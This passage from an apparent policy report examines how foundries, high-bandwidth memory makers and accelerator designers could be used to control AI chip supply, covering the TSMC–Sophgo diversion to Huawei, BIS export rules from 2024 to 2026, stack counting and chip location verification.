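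The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges these limits in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), noting that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A law could override the contracts, but performance would still be hard to judge. The bureau concluded that controls should depend on what firms can verify. The foundry knows the manufacturing generation immediately, and it can determine the number of transistors with the packaging firm.

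Transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. In 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could also stay below 50 billion per die and have a packaging firm join several dies. For example, two dies of 40 billion transistors each would not make the foundry suspicious but would make a product with 80 billion.

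### Dies for Sophgo in processors from Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and AI chips, was the main test of relying on TSMC. TSMC made the main die of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI processor from 2019 until September 2020, when American restrictions ended the arrangement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. Sophgo ordered the dies as its own products and was not on any US list of restricted companies at the time. According to a letter that the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) sent to BIS that August, TSMC produced about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, which then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly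 or indirectly (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*).

TechInsights, rather than TSMC, discovered the diversion in October 2024, when it opened a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, and stopped supplying Sophgo. The chip Sophgo had ordered closely resembled the Ascend 910 die that TSMC had once made for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, which relays a Reuters report.

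Sources disagree about whether TSMC made the 910B die. One of the Tom's Hardware articles says that SMIC makes it and that TSMC has no involvement, which contradicts the teardown. The evidence for the later 910C is firmer. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in multiple samples. That was a year after TSMC had stopped deliveries, so Huawei had evidently built up a stock.

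Estimates of the number of dies range from two million to nearly three million. The House Select Committee on China (2025) gave the commerce secretary the higher figure. The committee accepts that a Huawei system with 384 Ascend 910C processors outperforms an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The Nvidia rack equals about 164 H100s by the performance figures in National Law Review, so one 910C equals at least 0.43 H100s. If each 910C takes two dies, the diverted dies were enough for roughly 430,000 to 640,000 H100-equivalents, provided Huawei could find memory for all of them. Even the lower figure exceeds OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024.

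The US government put restrictions on TSMC after the teardown. In January 2025 it added 27 firms to the Entity List, including Sophgo and companies linked to it (South China Morning Post, *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*, 2025). In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The committee still described the penalty as potential in August 2026, so the legal question of what TSMC should have known is still unresolved.

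The figure of $1 billion fits the law, which caps such fines at twice the value of the transactions. Novruz (2026), in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*, describes a case where BIS imposed exactly that maximum on an American toolmaker for $126 million of illegal sales. Suppose a foundry keeps a share m of an order's value as profit and expects BIS to catch it with probability q. Taking a suspicious order pays if

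m > 2 × q

At a 50 percent profit, the order is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is at least one in four. This calculation leaves out damage to the foundry's standing in Washington, which probably worries TSMC more than the fine. A $500 million order is also only about 1.5 percent of TSMC's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, so the company had little reason to take a known risk for it. Careless checking, or contracts that discouraged checking, seem more likely explanations than greed, though nobody has published evidence that would settle this.

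The case is evidence against relying on one near-monopolist to notice diversion. TSMC was better able to recognise this die than any other company because it had made the earlier one, and searching its old layouts for similar designs might have found the match. No regulator required such a search. Outsiders found the problem by buying a product and opening it, after TSMC had delivered most of the dies.

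TSMC's market position helped the regulator once the company knew it was supplying Huawei through a front company. TSMC could end the supply with one decision, and as far as is publicly known, no other foundry outside China offered Huawei a comparable process through another front company. Huawei had to turn to SMIC, which produced a far lower share of working dies. In a market with ten leading foundries, another front company could have placed the same order elsewhere the next month.

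### The presumption of January 2025

Before 2025, a foundry could generally accept a customer's statement that a chip was below the performance limit unless something looked suspicious, so a front company could get restricted chips made by lying convincingly. BIS reversed this in January 2025 with its foundry due diligence rule. Foundries and packaging firms must now presume that a logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres if it is made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer or, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, if it uses non-planar transistors. They need a licence to send such a chip anywhere in the world unless a party BIS trusts vouches for it.

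Under the 2025 rule, any of three parties could rebut the presumption. A designer that BIS had approved or authorised could attest that the chip was below the performance limit. A foundry that packaged the chip itself outside the countries of concern, or one of the 24 approved packaging firms, could confirm the number of transistors in the finished product. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the presumption as a response to the risk of circumvention. Requiring a count for the finished product addresses attempts to get around the rule by joining several small dies.

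Approved designers are companies that BIS has vetted and named. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Boeing and Sony. Authorised designers are a wider group that BIS has not individually vetted. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country that BIS considers a reliable partner, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to let the foundry report on them every quarter.

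The authorised category was meant to be temporary. After a deadline, a designer can be authorised only if it has also applied for approval, and its authorised status lapses 180 days after it applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved this deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies on 31 December will therefore need approval by the end of June 2027, and a backlog at BIS could delay lawful orders at every leading foundry at once.

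The list could do more than keep chips from China. It is the closest thing to an official register of companies that may have advanced AI chips made, and BIS can revise or revoke a listing. One criterion for listing is how well an applicant guards against misuse and diversion of computing resources. The US government could in principle also require listed designers to build a security function into every accelerator, and rely on foundries to turn away designers who lost their listing. BIS has not proposed this, and as an export rule it would not cover chips made and used inside the United States.

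### Eighteen months of legal doubt

The 2025 rule specified which chips foundries had to treat as restricted, but the requirement to get a licence to ship those chips worldwide came from the AI Diffusion Rule of the same month. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that this had removed the licence requirement on which the foundry rule depended. A foundry could then presume that a chip was restricted and still ship it to an unvetted designer in Singapore or Malaysia without applying for a licence.

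Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, treated the matter as an ambiguity instead of a repeal. He wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. BIS issued guidance on related questions in May and June 2026 but did not settle this one.

For a year and a half, then, control over the layer that matters most for AI dies depended partly on a few companies being cautious. Having so few firms probably helped, since each knew that Washington was watching it and that another case like Sophgo's would be traced to one of three possible suppliers. But if TSMC's lawyers had read the rule differently, most of the world's leading-edge capacity would have immediately fallen outside the controls.

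### The foundry provisions of November 2026

BIS settled the question in its November 2026 rule, which requires a licence to send the restricted chips to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorised (National Law Review, 2026). The requirement no longer depends on the diffusion rule, which BIS formally withdrew at the same time. Moolenaar had suggested much the same amendment three months earlier.

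The rule also makes it harder to vouch for a chip if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of the groups of countries that BIS treats as higher risks, which include China, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil:

| Who vouches for the chip | Under the January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026, for designers tied to the listed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | Accepted | Accepted |
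| Foundry that packages the chip itself | Accepted | Not accepted |
| Approved packaging firm | Accepted | Not accepted |

A company headquartered in China cannot become approved or authorised, so a Chinese designer now appears unable to rebut the presumption. Its foundry needs a licence even for an ordinary phone processor. The presumption can also affect designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli companies do not qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

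TSMC has reportedly held several shipments, for both Chinese and other designers, while it checks whether they comply with a new BIS rule. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) attributes the report to Nikkei Asia and notes that TSMC had not confirmed it. The number and length of the delays are unknown. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* stresses that 16/14-nanometre chips go into phones, televisions and cars. The presumption about these chips dates from 2025, though the article presents it as new. The change is that many designers can no longer use a packager's transistor count to overcome the presumption.

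### Objections to relying on the foundries

The rule is broad because a foundry cannot tell a chip's performance from its layout. If it could, BIS could restrict only AI chips. Instead, BIS uses the manufacturing generation, which is easy to check but covers an enormous number of harmless products. Licences and approved lists reduce the harm to honest designers but create more work for officials. A required security circuit would suit a foundry better, because the foundry would only have to find a known pattern, not understand the rest of the chip. That advantage depends on someone defining which chips need the circuit, and a designer would have a strong incentive to describe an accelerator as something else.

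Relying on TSMC also makes it a single point of failure. One weak customer check let through millions of dies. An earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC would also stop most of the supply that the rule was meant to govern, though that danger exists with or without a rule. The obvious remedy for bad checks is a second party that does not depend on the foundry's information. A packaging firm could report how many dies it received and what it built from them, and a regulator could compare that report with the foundry's figures. Regular teardowns of suspicious accelerators, like the one that exposed the Sophgo dies, would be cheaper still.

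Taiwan's consent is harder to replace. Washington can threaten TSMC's access to American tools and customers, but Taiwan could forbid the company to give its customers' details to a foreign government. TSMC would then have to break one country's law or the other's. Taiwan has so far had good reasons to cooperate because it does not want its industry to equip the Chinese military. A rule aimed at AI developers in America or Europe would serve Taiwan's security much less, and foreign customers would object to TSMC sharing their orders. Asking Taiwan to put the reporting duty in its own law, with reports going first to Taipei, would probably last longer than a threat from Washington. TSMC's Arizona plants give the United States a fallback only for the chips made there.

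China could also retaliate, as it did over rare earths in 2025. Its options against TSMC itself look limited. TSMC loses little by refusing a Chinese order while its best lines are full, because another customer will take the space, and a boycott would deprive Chinese phone and car companies of chips they can't easily get elsewhere. Losing Chinese orders would hurt more on older lines, which may have room to spare, and the November rule covers some of those too. The more serious risk is that Beijing withholds minerals or puts pressure on Taiwan. A regulator that binds only the foundries can't protect against that, and the foundries would have no say in whether Washington then gave up the rule in a deal.

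## Makers of high-bandwidth memory

AI accelerators combine processor dies from a foundry with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from other companies. A Blackwell GPU, for example, needs eight stacks of HBM. A regulator could therefore use the memory makers' records to estimate how many accelerators could exist, and compare that estimate with the foundries' records and the designers' sales.

### Why the memory comes in stacks

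A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. In a simple design, a language model reads all of its parameters from memory for every word it produces. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes (GB), a chip that reads 8,000 GB a second, about the rate of a Blackwell GPU, can give one user at most 80 words a second. With a server's ordinary memory, at perhaps 500 GB a second, the limit would be five words a second.

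Reading speed depends on the number of data wires and the speed of each. An ordinary memory module has 64 wires, each carrying 6.4 gigabits a second, for a total of about 51 GB a second. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in Blackwell, has 1,024 wires, each carrying 8 gigabits a second, for a total of 1,024 GB a second. This many wires fit only because the stack sits right beside the processor. Each stack consists of eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with connections running vertically through the silicon.

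A memory stack with more layers is more likely to be faulty. If one bad layer ruins a stack and each layer has a 99 percent chance of surviving assembly, 89 percent of twelve-layer stacks work (0.99¹²). At 95 percent per layer, 54 percent do.

### Three makers with more orders than capacity

A newcomer needs an advanced DRAM process, a reliable way to stack the dies, and approval from the accelerator's designer, which can take months. Even the leader can stumble. SK Hynix had trouble with data signals in HBM4, the newest generation, which delayed customers' approval and pushed volume production into the third quarter of 2026. That account comes from TrendForce, by way of 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, which also gives Counterpoint Research's estimates for the second quarter. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) has the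 figures for all three makers:

| Share of HBM revenue | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman Index | 4,246 | 3,913 |

The second-quarter shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The broker Bernstein estimates that Samsung then overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion. The ranking of the three makers may change quickly, but a rule would still have to apply to all of them.

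The wider DRAM market has a fourth large firm, CXMT of China, with 9 percent of revenue in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). But no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026).

Supply is still short. In October 2026 SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that customers wanted more than twice what the company could deliver. SK Hynix has an interest in saying so, because customers who fear a shortage sign long contracts and pay deposits, but others in the industry agree. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in 2027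 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. HBM and ordinary DRAM share factory capacity, so makers can produce more HBM only by building plants or making less of something else.

Because of the shortage, memory makers lose little money by refusing a customer, as TSMC does when its lines are full. The shortage also raises the price smugglers can charge.

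### The control of December 2024

The United States used the three makers' position to slow China's production of its own accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explained that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM. It required a licence to send HBM to China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies based in those countries that take delivery elsewhere. The bureau presumes it will refuse a licence, except for shipments to companies from other countries that operate in China. The foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to stacks made abroad, so it applies to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron.

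BIS defined the controlled memory by its bandwidth divided by its area, with a threshold of 2 GB per second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack of about 121 square millimetres has a ratio of around 8.5, while the memory chips on a gaming card have a ratio below 1. Every HBM stack in production exceeded the threshold. Designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks.

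The same rule made it harder for Chinese firms to build their own supply. BIS restricts equipment for plants that make advanced DRAM, and it had identified those plants by circuit feature size. A plant could stack dies without meeting that definition. The new definition is also based on how much memory fits into each square millimetre, so it covers stacked dies.

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies, including Huawei, were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in expectation of a ban, and that China had accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The rule took effect on 2 December, but sellers did not have to comply with its memory provisions until 31 December, so deliveries could continue for four more weeks. The Ascend 910C samples in which TechInsights found TSMC dies in 2025 also contained memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. That memory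 could have come from these stockpiles or from later smuggling.

### How far memory has limited Chinese output

By September 2026 the memory shortage showed in the prices of Chinese AI chips. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, reports that Huawei had raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan, 20 to 50 percent above its quotes two months earlier. The older 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. The rival chip designer Cambricon and two smaller firms had also raised their prices.

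The worldwide shortage explains some of the high price that Chinese designers pay for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because it raises prices for everyone. But these designers now buy on the grey market, where the sources said HBM typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. The export control is the most likely reason for that difference.

Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report by The Information that Huawei has told some clients to find their own memory for its AI chips. If that is right, Huawei has more processors than stacks to go with them. The number of accelerators a company can finish is the smaller of two numbers:

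accelerators = min(dies ÷ dies per accelerator, stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

A company with enough dies for 500,000 accelerators but enough memory stacks for only 300,000 can finish 300,000. Losing 100,000 accelerators' worth of dies would not change its output, while losing stacks would reduce it at once. In 2026, a tighter memory control might therefore reduce Huawei's output more than a tighter foundry control would.

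China is still producing AI accelerators. According to The Standard's sources, Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller designers, doubled its planned 2026 shipments to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to 100,000 GPUs. Nobody has published a reliable count of the accelerators that China could not build because it lacked memory.

Huawei also says that its newest chips use its own HBM, without naming the manufacturer. A Chinese plant may be making it, or Huawei may be relabelling old stock or smuggled stacks. Old stock would run out, leaving the control as strong as before, but a working Chinese plant would gradually make the control obsolete.

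The control also has a gap that smugglers seem to have found. It covers HBM sold separately, while BIS applies its rules on finished chips to HBM already packaged with a processor. Those rules restrict only fast processors, so neither set of rules may cover a slow processor packaged with HBM. According to Stan, smugglers have brought HBM into China inside decoy processors and through Hong Kong. Someone in China would then have to detach the stacks without breaking them.

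### Selling only to known designers

The 2024 control blocks one group of buyers. A stricter rule would let memory makers sell only to designers on an official list, like BIS's existing list of approved designers for foundries. Under the 2024 control, a trading company in Malaysia with no apparent link to China could buy HBM without a licence unless the seller had reason to suspect the real customer. Under the stricter rule, the company would have to show who it was before it could buy.

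The makers already know their main customers well. SK Hynix has agreements of up to five years with 14 of them, covering more than half of its total production capacity in 2027 and 2028. These contracts include ordinary DRAM, and some of the buyers are cloud companies rather than chip designers, so the regulator would need separate figures for HBM. Those figures could show a new accelerator designer's plans years before its chips appeared.

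Only two governments would have to act. The United States can bind Micron directly, and South Korea can bind Samsung and SK Hynix. China also has some power over the Korean firms because both have memory plants there.

### Counting stacks

BIS has already tried stack counting on a small scale. An exception to the 2024 control allows some older, slower HBM to go to packaging plants in China. The designer must buy the stacks directly, and the seller must ship them straight to the packaging plant. If the plant does not belong to an American or allied company, it must send the finished chips back, and the exporter must compare the number of stacks in them with the number it sent. A difference of more than 1 percent stops further shipments until someone explains it. If nobody can, the exporter has 60 days to report it to BIS. American export filings have a separate code for these shipments, according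 to a US Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*.

The same comparison could cover the whole industry. Suppose the three makers report that they delivered 8.8 million stacks for Blackwell GPUs in a year. At eight stacks each, that is enough for 1.1 million GPUs. If Nvidia declares one million, the other 800,000 stacks could be in 100,000 undeclared GPUs, the equivalent of about 230,000 H100s.

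There are also innocent explanations. When a GPU fails after packaging, its eight stacks are usually lost too. Buyers may have added to their inventories, and some stacks are used for tests or kept as spares. The table assumes that buyers added two weeks' supply and used half a percent of their stacks for tests and spares. All the numbers are invented.

| | 5% of packaged GPUs fail | 2% fail |
|---|---|---|
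| Stacks beyond those in declared GPUs | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Lost in failed GPUs | 421,000 | 163,000 |
| Added to stocks | 324,000 | 314,000 |
| Tests and spares | 42,000 | 41,000 |
| Unexplained stacks | 13,000 | 282,000 |
| GPUs they could supply | about 1,600 | about 35,000 |

At the higher failure rate, almost no stacks are missing, but at the lower one, the unexplained stacks could supply a cluster of about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The regulator therefore cannot interpret the gap without knowing the failure rate to within about a percentage point, and packaging firms treat that rate as a business secret.

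A packaging firm could also exploit this uncertainty by reporting good stacks as scrap and selling them on the grey market, if buyers there pay several times the normal price. One extra percentage point of reported failures would hide about 85,000 stacks. A regulator could make this much harder by requiring a readable serial number on every stack and the return of failed GPUs for inspection. It would then know which stacks were missing and from which plant, and could look for their serial numbers in chips found elsewhere.

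The regulator should ask makers to report output in stacks, rather than gigabytes or dies. 董 reports that, according to SK Hynix, some customers are moving from twelve-layer to eight-layer stacks to get more stacks from the same scarce memory. From 96 million DRAM dies, a maker can build 8 million twelve-layer stacks or 12 million eight-layer stacks. At eight stacks per GPU, that is enough for 1 million or 1.5 million GPUs. The regulator also needs to know which product the stacks are for, because an H100 has five working stacks and a Blackwell GPU has eight.

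Customs data already provide a crude check. Bernstein based its third-quarter estimates on South Korean export statistics, which report exports separately for the regions where Samsung and SK Hynix finish their HBM. The statistics also show destinations, and Malaysia received 22 percent of September's exports. But they record value and weight, not the number of stacks. Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's, but Bernstein did not conclude that Samsung's prices were four times as high.

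Counts of memory stacks would be most useful alongside a foundry's counts of processor dies. Anyone hiding 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would have to conceal 200,000 dies at TSMC and 800,000 stacks from one or more memory makers. Both counts would miss chips made entirely by Chinese suppliers.

### Uses and designs that escape

The maker of a memory stack knows no more than a foundry does about what an accelerator computes, because the stack holds whatever data the processor sends it. Withholding memory, like withholding lithography machines, affects only future accelerators.

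Some designs do not use HBM. The Groq 3 LPU, the Nvidia accelerator that Samsung manufactures, keeps its working data in memory built into the processor die. Gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory. Nvidia's fastest current gaming card, the RTX 5090, reads about 1,800 GB a second, so four or five of them match the memory speed of one Blackwell GPU, though the links between the cards are much slower. These alternatives are better suited to running finished models than to training the largest ones, for which HBM remains hard to replace.

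High HBM prices already give designers a reason to look for alternatives, and a strict rule on HBM would give them another. BIS drafted its threshold to cover any DRAM product that is fast enough for its size, whatever its maker calls it. The memory inside a Groq die is not DRAM and never passes through a memory maker, so a regulator would have to rely on the foundry to count those chips.

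## Designers of AI accelerators

The designer decides what the finished accelerator does, and foundries and memory makers build parts to that design, so the designer is the most natural target for a hardware mandate. A few years ago, a mandate on designers would have applied to Nvidia and hardly anyone else. Several large cloud companies now design accelerators too, and a mandate would have to bind about six firms to cover nearly everything designed outside China. All six are American, so Congress could bind them with one law.

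### What only the designer can do

An accelerator runs firmware, built-in software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. The designer writes the firmware and signs each version with a secret key. At startup, the chip checks the signature against a value the designer fixed permanently in the hardware, and it will not run firmware that someone else has written or altered. A foundry or cloud company therefore cannot add or remove firmware functions.

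Recent accelerators also hold a second kind of secret key, unique to each chip, which proves the chip's identity in a timed location check. A chip in southern Malaysia can answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. If smugglers took it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Singapore, the answer would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow network can also delay an answer, so the server would repeat the test and keep the fastest time. If a chip never answers, someone has to look for it in person.

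The designer may be able to add this check without changing any circuits. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside its processors. Major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has estimated that the software route could take as little as six months. A firmware update could also reach chips that Nvidia has already sold, unlike a mandate for new circuits. But the owners would have to install the update, which smugglers would not do.

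The cost of verifying chip locations looks small, although estimates differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts it below $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. IAPS also estimated that the checks would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware and related services was $102 billion in the year to January 2025, so even the higher figure would be only about 0.01% of that revenue.

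Someone who can open a chip may be able to extract its key. A computer in Malaysia could then use the key to answer location checks meant for a chip in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware, which would be harder for a smuggler to copy than a key. The method recognised up to 100 percent of GPUs in small tests, but nobody knows how well it would work on millions of them.

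### Nvidia's falling share

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of all the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 fell from 100 percent early that year to 65 percent at the end of 2025, when Google had 18 percent. The actual fall was probably smaller, because Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so Nvidia's 100 percent partly reflects missing records. Google had been designing its TPUs with the American chip company Broadcom since 2014.

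Nvidia's share of revenue is higher than its share of capacity because Nvidia charges more for the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At a gross margin of 75 percent, it would sell for $25,600. If a design partner sold Google an equally fast chip with the same production cost at a margin of 50 percent, the price would be $12,800. Nvidia would then receive twice as much revenue per unit of computing power, and 65 percent of capacity would bring it 79 percent of revenue. Including the networking equipment Nvidia sells with its chips would raise this to about 82 percent. To have 86 percent of revenue with 65 percent of capacity, Nvidia would need about 3.3 times as much revenue per unit as everyone else. Revenue figures also usually cover one year's sales, while Epoch AI's capacity shares cover everything sold since its records began.

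A regulator who relied on revenue would therefore underestimate the custom chips (also called ASICs), which large buyers design mainly for their own use. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes the main programmes:

| Designer | Chip | Partner | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Broadcom, MediaTek | Anthropic alone committed to use up to 1 million |
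| Amazon | Trainium | Marvell | More than 1 million deployed by December 2025 |
| Meta | MTIA | Broadcom | Hundreds of thousands, for running finished models |
| Microsoft | Maia | Marvell | Latest version in use since January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not yet named | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts planned, the first due in late 2026 |

In May 2026, Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70 percent and its share of TSMC's main advanced packaging capacity at about 60 percent. It did not state what the market share measures. It also cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026. Custom chip shipments were expected to grow 44.6 percent that year, compared with 16.1 percent for GPUs that any customer can buy. If both rates held for another year, custom chips would be in about 32 percent of AI servers shipped in 2027.

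Some programmes fall short. Tesla closed its Dojo project in 2025, Intel missed its targets for the Gaudi accelerator, and Microsoft's first Maia reportedly never ran AI services at scale. A regulator would still have to follow every programme, because one can grow in two years from a few test chips to a large part of a company's computing power.

### How many designers a mandate must bind

The count should start with capacity designed outside China, because a mandate from Washington or its allies would have little effect on Huawei and other Chinese designers. In October 2026 Aqib Zakaria, on ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, put Chinese-designed chips in China at about 1 million H100-equivalents, compared with more than 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States. If Chinese designers had between 3 and 6 percent of Epoch AI's world total at the end of 2025, the binding counts would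 be roughly:

| Share of non-Chinese capacity | Designers to bind | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | Nvidia and Google |
| 95% | 3 or 4 | Also Amazon, and probably AMD |
| 99% | About 6 | Also Microsoft and Meta |

Nvidia and Google together had 83 percent of the world total, or 86 to 88 percent excluding Chinese chips. A mandate on those two alone would not have covered around 2 million H100-equivalents. Amazon and AMD had nearly all the rest of the non-Chinese total. Adding one of them to the mandate would bring coverage of that total to 95 percent only if that company had at least about 60 percent of the two companies' combined share.

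The figure for 99 percent is the least certain because Epoch AI does not count Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, though it believes both companies make far fewer accelerators than Google or Amazon. One percent of a world total of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000. Microsoft's Maia 200 is worth about 2.5 H100s by its published speed, so about 60,000 of them would give Microsoft a large enough share to matter for a 99 percent target. OpenAI would probably be the seventh designer once its chips arrive in volume.

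Because the market for custom chips is growing quickly, the regulator's rules should cover all six designers from the start, along with any newcomer above a set volume. Six is still a small number, but covering them all would mean more work for inspectors. Each company has its own circuits and firmware, so a test written for an Nvidia GPU would not work on a TPU.

### Design partners

Broadcom and Marvell have roughly 95 percent of the market for helping other firms design custom accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware. A mandate on Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Marvell would therefore miss only about 5 percent of custom chips. If custom chips are 28 percent of new accelerators, the mandate would cover almost 99 percent of new supply. The list of firms would also stay the same if another cloud company started a custom chip programme, as long as it hired Broadcom or Marvell.

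Design partners such as Broadcom control only part of the work. Google decides the architecture of the TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom can therefore count the chips, put a required circuit into the layout, and decline the job if Google wants the circuit removed. But it could not guarantee that the circuit stays on if Google writes the firmware and holds the signing keys.

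Customers can also change partners. Google already uses the Taiwanese company MediaTek alongside Broadcom, and Amazon has its own design house, Annapurna Labs. A rule that applied only to partners would give Google and Amazon a reason to do more of the physical design themselves. It makes more sense to put the mandate on the company whose name is on the chip and require the partner to report how many chips it ordered. The partner's report would also help with Chinese customers such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner and a confirmed Broadcom client, because they could more easily ignore a duty placed on them directly.

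### Chips that stay with their owner

Google keeps most TPUs in its own data centres and rents out time on them. It could argue that a location check on these chips is pointless, because nobody resells them and an auditor can inspect Google's records and buildings. But the check might be only a small burden on Google. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent, already tracks its TPUs across its data centres to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

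Exempting chips that companies design for their own use would leave out a lot of computing power. Google held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Companies can also sell exempt chips later. Epoch AI expected Google to begin selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, and Meta discussed large TPU deployments with Google in February 2026. If the exemption ended at the first sale, Google would need to have built the required function into the chips before selling them. Owners may also sell old chips second-hand when they replace them.

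Whether a chip needs a built-in control function also depends on what the function is for. A location check mostly guards against resale, so audits could replace it as long as the chips are not moved. A function that recorded large training runs would be as relevant to Google's chips as to Nvidia's, since Google trains leading models on TPUs. But Google would write the firmware that monitors its own training, and could sign a version without the function. An outside body would have to test the firmware on chips in service, or Google would have to let one approve each version before installation.

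### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act comes closest to requiring accelerator designers to build in specific features, but its scope is narrow. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, and eight House members from both parties introduced theirs. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate bill covered the two export categories for high-performance AI chips and the computers that contain them. Exporters would have to add a security mechanism and tell the government about credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

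The bill applies to exports, so an accelerator Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas would not need the mechanism. Nvidia might still install the same firmware everywhere because one version is simpler to maintain. Google would have to comply for TPUs it sent to its own data centres abroad if their performance put them in a covered category.

The House text lets the company establish where chips are by inspecting the site, making a sworn declaration, or using signals from the chip, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review considers signals the hardest of the three to evade. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that they were also the cheapest.

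The CSET result is plausible because one server can check every chip in its region, while the cost of inspections rises with the number of buildings. If 1,000 foreign sites each needed two inspections a year at a hypothetical $20,000 each, the inspections would cost $40 million, more than three times the upper estimate for the servers. A sworn declaration is quick to write, so the main expense is presumably checking whether it is true. Data centres that owners keep off the internet for security still need inspections, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, cites them as a reason for allowing audits.

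Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor and a physicist, plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and the processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Designers would then control whether their chips worked after they were sold. That is much closer to what some researchers want for AI governance, but it would be much harder to sell to foreign customers.

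### Supporters, opponents and Congress

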